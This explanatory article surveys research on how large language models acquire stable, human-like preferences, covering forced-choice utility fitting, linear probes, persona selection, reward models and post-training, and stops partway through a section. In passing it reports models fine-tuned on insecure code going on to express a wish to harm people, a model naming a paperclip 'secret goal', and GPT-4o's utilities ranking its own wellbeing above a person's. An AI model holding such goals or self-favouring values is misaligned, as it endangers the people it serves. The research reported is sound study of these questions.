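# How very large language models come to have simple, human-like preference representations

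## What there is to explain: simple preferences in very large models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Assistants built on such networks, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also make choices. An assistant that is offered two tasks, or asked which of two states of the world it would prefer, usually gives the same answer when asked again. Since 2025, researchers have found that these choices are also consistent enough across hundreds of options that a list with one number per option predicts most of the choices. In several models, a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activity recovers much of that list.

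Very large language models turn out to have something like a single scale from bad to good, though nobody designed them to have one. With billions of adjustable numbers, they could in principle hold a separate rule for every kind of choice. Most of what ranks at the top and bottom of the scale would not surprise a human reader. In this literature, "preference" means a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

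### Inside the model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training sets the model's *parameters*, the fixed numbers that determine how it processes any text. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they change with every prompt.

The network is a stack of layers. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers) called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back into it. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google whose internals researchers can inspect, has 62 layers and a residual stream 5,376 numbers wide, according to the architecture listing in Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025).

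One can picture those 5,376 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space, and how far an activation extends along it is a single number. In three dimensions, for example, the activation (2, −1, 4) extends 4.4 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, because 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4. Something is *low-dimensional* when one or a few such numbers are enough to describe it.

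To find a direction that carries some quantity, researchers fit a *linear probe*, which predicts the quantity from a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, ŷ = w·x + b. Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Researchers choose w and b so that the predictions match known values on some examples, then test the probe on examples not used in the fit. The weights give the direction. If the probe passes this test, the quantity can be read from the activations with a simple weighted sum, but the model may not use it. Similarly, the reading on a thermometer taped to a car's bonnet tracks how hard the engine is working, although nothing in the engine depends on that reading.

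*Steering* tests whether the model uses the direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and checks whether its behaviour changes. In the toy case, adding twice the direction turns (2, −1, 4) into (3.2, −1, 5.6) and raises the reading from 4.4 to 6.4. If the model's choices change with the reading, then the direction, or something entangled with it, influences them.

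### From base model to assistant

Language models are trained in stages, and much of the debate about where their preferences come from is about which stage produces them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text opens like a recipe or an angry letter, the model continues it as one.

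*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It can include supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies; preference optimisation, where it learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies; and reinforcement learning, where the model writes replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Gemma-3-27B was pre-trained on 14 trillion tokens of text and images. In post-training, the model learned to match the outputs of a large assistant model and went through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning and following instructions, and discouraged harmful output. Some of the rewards came from models trained on human feedback, so human judgements of better and worse entered post-training directly. The pre-training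 data also contained such judgements, because people's writing is full of them, and this is one reason it is hard to tell which stage a preference came from.

A model can also play many characters, or *personas*. Post-training makes the Assistant the default persona, which the model uses unless prompted to play another. A measured preference always belongs to a model in some persona, usually the Assistant.

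### How to measure a preference

Economists study preferences by offering people choices, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) applies the same method to language models. The prompt describes two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to answer with one letter. Researchers call this a *forced choice* because the model can't answer that it likes both equally. The outcomes include receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, an asteroid devastating the Earth, global poverty falling by 10%, and a selection of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan.

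For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times and in both orders, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answer to vary. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. If they had used only one order, this would have looked like a firm preference. At $10,000 the model chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They interpret the fixed "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick one option, though a bias towards one letter that appears only when the model has no other reason to choose would look the same. Averaging over the two orders corrects for the effect in either case by turning "always A" into 50–50, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better across many models.

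The raw result is a probability for each pair of options. The next step replaces pairs with single options. A *utility* is a number given to each option so that differences between the numbers predict choices. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and treats an option's utility as slightly different on every occasion: a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The difference between two independent draws of this kind also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chooser picks x whenever the difference comes out above zero, so

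P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose x has mean 1.0 and y has mean 0.2, each with variance 0.5. The means differ by 0.8 and the variances add up to 1, so the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.8/√1), or about 0.79. If both variances were 2, the same difference in means would give only Φ(0.8/√4), or about 0.66. In practice, a computer works backwards from the model's choices, searching for the means and variances that fit them best.

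The formula uses only the differences between means, so adding 10 to every mean changes no prediction. The choices therefore don't determine a zero point. To compare utilities between settings, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had to choose one, and set the utility of the outcome "no change" to zero. Because the zero point is a convention, a positive utility does not mean that the model rates an outcome as good. Unlike a fitted utility, *valence*, the positive or negative quality of a state, word or event, has a meaningful neutral point.

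The formula also rules out *cycles*, in which x usually beats y, y usually beats z, and z usually beats x. The first two preferences put μx above μy and μy above μz, so x must usually beat z. Cycles and wrong predictions on choices that the researchers kept out of the fit are therefore both signs that a single scale does not fit. A good fit is far from automatic, because 500 options make 124,750 pairs, and 500 means and 500 variances have to account for all of them.

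### More capable models choose more coherently

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure with 500 outcomes on 23 models. They ranked the models by their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which larger models tend to score higher. Models with higher scores were more decisive and had fewer cycles in their choices, and predictions of their held-out choices were more accurate. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices across three pairs form a cycle.

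In more capable models, the numbers were also more like utilities in the economist's sense. These models valued a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average utility of its possible results. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

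The researchers then gave the model each outcome by itself and trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. The probes grew more accurate with scale, and in the larger models they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted freely to the choices. So when a large model reads about an outcome, it already computes something from which a weighted sum can recover the outcome's rank. That might be an estimate of the outcome's worth, or a set of facts about it that happen to correlate with its rank.

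All the models Mazeika and colleagues listed were chat models, which had been through post-training, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the training that large assistants receive.

A model that only answers "A" or "B" doesn't have to act on its choice, which is an old worry about surveys of people too. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by making 20 newer models carry out whichever task they picked. The trend held up fairly well. On 200 questions in the style of the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). More capable models also had stronger preferences on professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of paid work, but the evidence for a decline in cycles was weaker. Leaving out the models with a strong bias towards one position on the page reduced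 the correlation to −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with the 13 models that remained.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, returned to pairs of described outcomes, testing seven recent models on religions, animal species, countries and policies. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. They then tested whether these preferences affected the quality of the models' work. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, whose sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked either high or low if the entry won. Blind judges, also language models, chose the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the prompt included a plain request to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons,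 so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it. The fitted utilities therefore predict choices, but in these tasks the preferences did not lead the models to do better work, and in this respect they are unlike human wants.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the coherence result more directly in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the 2025 experiments and built a ladder around each, with three weaker versions below the original and three stronger ones above. They kept 100 ladders after an audit. A chooser who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so an outcome's win rate against a fixed alternative should never fall as the outcome improves. With reasoning switched off, only 25.3% of the win-rate curves met this condition in the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54.1% in the middle one and 41.3% in the largest. Letting the models reason before answering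 raised the figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, with the middle model still scoring highest.

The test is deliberately strict, since a curve fails if it dips at even one of seven points, however slightly. Three sizes from one family are also weak evidence against a trend across models that range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. But Ajayi and colleagues raise a problem that the low cycle rates do not resolve, which is that a utility function can fit a fixed list of options very well and still generalize poorly to close variants of those options. The evidence still supports the claim that capable assistants choose among a given set of options much as if they had a single scale, which is narrower than the claim that "models have coherent values". How far the same scale applies beyond that set is in dispute.

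### The puzzle in one model

Gemma-3-27B illustrates the contrast between size and simplicity. Google DeepMind counts 25.6 billion parameters in the main network, 1.4 billion in the table that turns tokens into vectors, and 0.4 billion in the part that handles images. Across the model's 62 layers, the residual stream at a single token has about 333,000 values.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had this model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000. The pool mixed real user requests with competition mathematics, routine instructions and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the 5,376 numbers in the residual stream at one layer, at the token that closes the user's message. On tasks the probe had never seen, its predictions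 correlated with the utilities at 0.867. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation explained, so one direction in a space of 5,376 dimensions accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the model's utilities.

Testing on unseen tasks matters because the probe had 5,376 weights and only 4,000 training tasks. A probe with more weights than tasks can reproduce the training utilities almost perfectly even if the activations have nothing to do with preference. To guard against this, Gilg and colleagues penalized large weights and judged the probe by its predictions on tasks they had kept out of training.

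They call the direction the *preference vector*. In further experiments, they changed the persona and steered along the vector. They conclude from the results that the vector is an *evaluative representation*, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its context, not merely what the thing is. They do not claim that the model has experiences, and they did not test for any.

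### Three questions and four views

"Where do the preferences come from?" bundles together questions that can have different answers.

One question is why the representation is simple. A network this size might have stored its preferences separately for each topic, so that whatever led it to avoid forgery had nothing in common with whatever led it to avoid dull lists.

Another thing to explain is why the scale is human-like. Gemma's Assistant ranks a comic story set in a television drama near the top, and requests for help with bribing employees or passing off herbal supplements as a cure for ageing near the bottom. A simple scale could have ranked prompts by anything, even their length. The models that Wang and colleagues tested were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors.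 Many people would do the same, though the experiment had no human participants for comparison.

The remaining question is when in training the representation arises. The base model may already contain the scale, post-training may create it, or post-training may connect an existing scale to the Assistant's choices. Studies of finished assistants cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

There are four possible explanations. The first is that human writing contains so much evaluation that a model cannot learn to predict it without learning a scale of good and bad. The second is that the preferences arise during post-training, when developers reward some replies over others to make an assistant. The third is that large networks tend to learn simple shared structure for anything they need often, whatever its content. The fourth is that the measurement methods (forced choices, one-number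 utilities and linear probes) would make almost any consistent chooser look simple.

These views explain different things. Human writing would best explain why the preferences resemble people's, and would place their origin in pre-training. Post-training would explain the timing and the preferences peculiar to assistants. The way large networks learn would explain the simplicity, but little about what the scale contains. All three could be true. A model might learn a human scale from text and store it along one direction because large networks store things that way, and post-training might then determine where the Assistant places each option on it. The measurement view leaves less for the others to explain. A utility is one number by definition, and a linear probe returns exactly one direction whatever its target, so some of the simplicity was bound to appear.

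## The view that preferences are learned from human writing

Most human writing reflects what somebody wants. Reviews, complaints, novels and forum arguments all involve someone preferring one thing to another, so a network that has to predict such text does better if it keeps track of who wants what. On this view, a language model's scale of good and bad first developed because it helped the model predict what people write.

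### Why prediction rewards an estimate of good and bad

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, show the mechanism with a short story. They gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opening and let it continue. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for his whole career. He has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

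Suppose this story appeared in the training text and a model had to predict the word "lukewarm". A model that represented only the friend's request for a reference would give a high probability to a word like "glowing", and might give "lukewarm" 5%. A model that also represented what David wants might give it 40%. (Both figures are invented.) In pre-training, the penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In base 2, the penalty for "lukewarm" is 4.3 bits for the first model and 1.3 bits for the second. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this penalty, so over millions of such passages it favours networks that compute what the characters want.

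Linda getting the job is good for Linda and bad for David, and a model needs both facts to predict what each does next. It therefore has to represent how good something is for a particular person, identified from context, rather than keep a fixed list of good and bad things. A network could compute this separately for every kind of character and every kind of good, or it could reuse one general scale and change only which person it applies to. The argument from prediction favors the second option but doesn't guarantee that networks use it.

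*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the argument in general terms. Writers have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and produce text to carry it out. The model is given only the text, but the start of a document is evidence about its author, and a good guess about the author helps the model predict the rest.

Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions (A), a third believed a different set (B), and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. Although the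 encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, each article had a single author, and the network learned to distinguish the types of author.

Those authors had beliefs but no desires. An older experiment comes closer to preference. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. That unit alone separated favourable from unfavourable film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. Andreas recounts that fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value also controlled whether the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

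So prediction alone, without post-training, can produce a one-number scale of good and bad that influences behaviour. Reviews are an unusually favourable case, though, because almost every sentence depends on whether the writer liked the product. In an encyclopedia or a computer program, the writer's approval rarely helps to predict the next word. And the unit tracked the reviewer's opinion, which is different from a preference that guides the model's own choices.

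### From many characters to one Assistant

A base model that can estimate what any author wants has no obvious reason to want anything itself. The essay *Simulators*, published under the name janus in September 2022, made this its central point. Janus distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and other processes in the text it generates. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and we attribute the result to the student, not to the laws. Similarly, the same network can continue the diary of a miser or of a saint.

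Janus states this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. Janus adds that human text records people with incompatible goals, so a utility function summarizes it poorly. If that is right, learning from human text doesn't fully explain why finished assistants make coherent choices, because something must also narrow the many characters a model can simulate to one.

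Marks and colleagues offer such an explanation, which they call the persona selection model. They credit *Simulators* and Andreas, among others, with the underlying idea. In the formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model*, pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over personas, which includes many guesses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. If the Assistant gives reply y to prompt x, personas that would probably give that reply become more likely and the others less so. This is Bayes' rule:

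P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Models that researchers trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues explain this surprising result by treating each training example as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose the Assistant has a 95% probability of being a conscientious programmer, who would slip a security hole into their code 1% of the time, and a 5% probability of being a malicious one, who would do so 60% of the time. After one example of such code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 76%. The effect did not spread to other conversations when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. A conscientious programmer would also comply with that request, so complying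 is not evidence of malice.

The model implies that developers don't have to teach the Assistant its likes and dislikes one topic at a time. Given evidence that the Assistant is helpful and honest, the language model infers what kind of person it is and gives it the other tastes that human writing attributes to such people. This would explain why an assistant has human-like opinions about kayaks and fry cooks, topics its developers probably never trained it on.

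Some of the evidence is behaviour that post-training had no apparent reason to produce. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When Claude Opus 4 was given the first words of a thought about its secret goal, it named making paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in fiction. Other evidence comes from inside the networks. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a pattern of activity that appears in stories about characters facing ethical dilemmas also appears when the Assistant faces one. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is. They also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and they don't claim that the Assistant is the same character in all contexts.

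### Larger models agree more

If preferences come from human writing, models trained on similar writing should develop similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treated the utilities of each of their 23 models as a vector and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity rose substantially with the models' MMLU scores, and the spread in utilities between models with neighbouring scores fell. They call this utility convergence and hypothesize that extensive pre-training on overlapping data causes it, but they did not test this by changing the data.

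Noise could account for part of the trend. Weaker models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities are less reliable. If two models have the same underlying ranking, and each one's measured utilities correlate with it at 0.5 with independent errors, the two sets of utilities will correlate with each other at only 0.25. If each set correlates with the ranking at 0.9, they will correlate with each other at 0.81. Measured agreement would more than triple without any change in the underlying ranking. Similar post-training at different companies could also produce the convergence, since all 23 were chat models.

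### Reward models and the networks they start from

A better test would be to give different pretrained networks identical post-training and see whether their values still differed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, came close to this by studying reward models, which are language models retrained to output a score instead of text. Developers train a reward model on pairs of replies with one marked as better, and use its scores to train an assistant. If the scores depended only on those comparisons, the starting network would not affect them.

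The team already had a hint that it did. In 2025 they had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". A model built on Meta's Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, gave its highest scores to "Freedom".

The 2026 work tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" words, such as *success* and *capability*, concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as *love* and *friends*, concern relationships. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based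 models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference was one of degree, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups' top ten, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference earlier in training. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. These probabilities showed the same split between agency and communion in the assistants Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and in their pretrained versions, before any assistant training.

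They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning multiplies a model's original probability for each reply by an exponential function of its reward. Running this backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a word acts as the reward that would turn one model into the other. Because the raw ratio can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write, they weighted it by the average probability:

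score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the word. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.6, the score is 0.35 × ln 6, or about 0.63. If both are a thousand times smaller, the ratio is the same but the score is 0.0006. For the change from the small Gemma assistant to the small Llama one, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 assistants, and the gap was generally larger for larger models.

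A gap that widens with model size is compatible with utility convergence, because two models' preferences can become more similar across 500 outcomes overall while differing more on one particular point. The weighted score also grows when a larger model simply puts more probability on its most likely answer.

To find out how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small assistants, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a second dataset, in sizes from 13,000 to 106,000, more comparisons shrank the gap further, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more. Reward models trained from a third network, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's and still differed from Llama's at the largest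 quantity. Llama and Gemma reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's training method was designed to preserve the original network's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its leanings as well.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference data creates a model's preferences from scratch. They are less conclusive about whether the preferences come from pre-training, because the reward models in the training experiments started from assistants rather than base models. The evidence for pre-training is that the two pretrained networks differ in the same way, but that comparison covers only one pair of small models. It does suggest how a prediction could become a value. In a pretrained model, the probability of "Love" estimates how likely a writer is to give that answer, and after retraining, the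 same leaning helps determine which replies score well.

### Moral judgements without moral training

If preferences are learned from human writing, a base model should also be able to reproduce people's explicit moral judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Direct questions worked badly. When asked whether claims like "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" are true, Llama-3.1-8B matched crowdsourced human judgements barely more often than chance, and the 70-billion-parameter version matched them about 75% of the time.

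They then used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which needs no human labels. It randomly labels a few claims true or false, then keeps adding and changing labels. It mostly keeps changes that make each label easier for the model to predict from all the others, and it rules out contradictions. The resulting labels matched the human judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models. The chat versions of the same models matched them less often when asked directly.

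The gains were uneven on a second benchmark, ETHICS, which covers several moral frameworks. The base model Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday right and wrong, but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian questions. Those questions ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, so they are the closest in the benchmark to a comparison of utilities. They were the hardest for every model, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better on them than Mistral, scoring 76% before the procedure and 82% after it.

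Base models can therefore sort actions much as people do, and they must have learned this from pre-training text. That text may have included some of the test cases themselves, since ETHICS dates from 2021 and took its longer cases from Reddit. But being able to reproduce what people condemn is different from being disposed to avoid it.

### Many writers, one default

Writers disagree about so much that this view still needs an explanation for why their writing would produce one default set of preferences. This may be partly because they disagree less than they seem to. Supporters of rival parties, for example, would all prefer that an asteroid miss the Earth. If people agree this widely about many of the outcomes in a preference test, almost any persona from human writing would put roughly the same outcomes at the top and bottom. Models should then differ mainly where writers do. Love and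 freedom fit this well, since nearly everyone praises both but people disagree about which comes first.

Models' political preferences fit this view badly. Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities for 150 proposals on American policy and found most models tightly clustered, in line with earlier reports that assistants lean left. American writers' opinions on health care and immigration vary more. Perhaps the training text over-represents one side, or post-training selects a polite professional character who tends to hold those opinions in human writing, or the people who rated replies held them. Some of the models' other values hardly look human. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A defender of the human-writing view could attribute the second preference to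 fiction about self-interested machines, but it is harder to think of writing that would teach the first.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that human writing did not by itself make Claude Sonnet 4.5 favour the outcomes its Assistant prefers, though it may have supplied the candidate preferences. In the prompt, a user announces that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the Assistant must do, and the text stops just before the result. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, its base model typically gave each result about 50%. The result is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of persona selection, because the Assistant's preferences affected the prediction even though the coin toss falls in the user's part of the text,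 where the Assistant isn't speaking.

Differences between models trained on similar text are easier to reconcile with this view. Developers choose different sources and filter them differently, which would give each model a different starting distribution over personas. Suppose an agency-minded Assistant starts out four times as likely as a communion-minded one in one model, and a quarter as likely in another. By Bayes' rule, identical evidence multiplies both ratios by the same factor. If the evidence consists mostly of better and worse answers about code and homework, that factor is close to one and each model stays near its starting ratio. Christian and colleagues observed that the differences narrowed slowly, as one would expect if each comparison carried only a little information about love and freedom.

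Because this view can attribute both agreement and disagreement to the training text, researchers need to test it by changing the text and measuring the result. Marks and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Tice and colleagues (2026). Increasing the share of pre-training text that described AI systems behaving badly made the finished assistants behave worse, and increasing the share that described good behavior made them behave better.

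## The view that post-training creates the preferences

A base model can continue a Republican's letter as readily as a Democrat's, so it is hard to tell which party it prefers, and asking it doesn't settle the question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, and the models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the answer format, which base models haven't learned, and don't treat it as evidence of the models' values.

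If a base model only simulates characters, as janus argued, it may have no preferences of its own. Post-training makes the model speak as one character, the Assistant, and rewards some of the Assistant's replies over others. On this view, before post-training nothing exists that could prefer a dice problem to planning a mass poisoning. The coin-toss experiment fits this account, since the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the task its Assistant prefers and the base model typically did not.

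### A training signal with one number in it

Post-training might also explain why the preferences fall on a single scale, because common methods reduce every reply to one number. To build a reward model, developers take a language model and swap its last layer. The original layer turns the residual stream into a score for each of roughly 50,000 tokens. The new one turns it into a single number, the reward r, as the 2024 post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains. Training then fits the network to people's choices between pairs of replies, using the Bradley–Terry model:

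P(first preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two replies to a question about wine stains score 1.5 and 0.3, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is σ(1.2), or 0.77. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.26 if the rater preferred the first reply and 1.46 if not. The Thurstonian formula that researchers use to measure an assistant's utilities is the same except that it uses a slightly different curve and adds variances, so the training and the measurement assume the same kind of scale.

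Human raters as a group don't always supply a consistent ranking. Suppose three raters rank replies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such a group preference. To match the two-thirds majorities, the reward for A would have to exceed that for B by ln 2, or 0.69, and B would have to exceed C, and C exceed A, by the same amount. These differences add up to 2.08, but differences in reward around a loop always add up to zero, a condition that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states in general form. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward.

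According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), some reward models grade several qualities separately but still combine the grades into one number for the final decision. Reward training therefore passes on a consistent ranking even if the feedback was inconsistent, which could be why finished assistants have so few cycles in their choices. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small chat models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had also been through post-training, and they had more cycles than the large ones.

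Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Like the score that Christian and colleagues derived from two models' probabilities, its implicit reward comes from how much training has changed the probability of a reply. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the formula for reply y to prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

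π_old and π_new are the probabilities of the reply before and after training, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the Z(x) terms cancel, and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred reply 20 times as likely as before and the rejected reply a twentieth as likely. Without the shared Z(x) term, their implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30 and −0.30, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.60), or 0.65. Before training, both rewards were zero and the predicted probability was 0.5.

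The term cancels because both methods compare replies to the same prompt. Adding 50 to the reward of every possible reply to a request for a forged contract would therefore change no prediction. Neither formula ranks the forgery request against a request for a limerick, but Gilg and colleagues measured that kind of choice, so a scale that covers different tasks has to come from how the network generalizes.

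### What raters reward

A single number could still summarize hundreds of considerations. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for those considerations in seven datasets of human comparisons between pairs of replies, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. They converted both replies in each pair into embeddings (vectors that summarize a text's meaning) and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild vectors from a short list of parts. It described the differences in each dataset with 32 features, about four of which were active for any given pair.

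A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept a description only if another model could use it to predict the feature on new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The 32 features scored 0.672 on average, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its gain over guessing. Movva and colleagues chose to use 32 features, but they report that longer lists barely improved the predictions.

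Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) reached a similar result in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and sorted its 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories. Of these categories, 21 covered more than 89% of the reasons, and clarity figured in almost half the votes. But the categories are broad, and "clarity" includes 474 different reasons.

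Some of what people reward is also hard to describe. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) studied real decisions, including which code was accepted into projects, which papers won prizes and which stories readers voted for. It compared named criteria and automatic checks with models trained directly on the texts. The criteria and checks accounted for at least 85% of preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but for 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. An assistant trained on raw comparisons could also learn the part of preference that the criteria and checks missed.

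The short lists mostly describe how to write a reply. In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. This could explain why an assistant favors bullet points, but it has little bearing on whether the assistant would rather have a kayak or a job at McDonald's. The datasets also conflict, since jokes help a reply on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Refusing a request lowers a reply's predicted win rate by 31 points in the Arena data, while in HH-RLHF going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14.

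Training on refusals may supply part of the missing scale across tasks. If raters prefer that the assistant help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, it has to judge the task from the request alone. That judgement would put bribery and fake cures at the bottom, where Gemma puts them, but it would not explain why a comic story ranks above a dull but harmless chore.

### Values at each stage of post-training

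Reward is only one part of post-training, and probably not the main influence on an assistant's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

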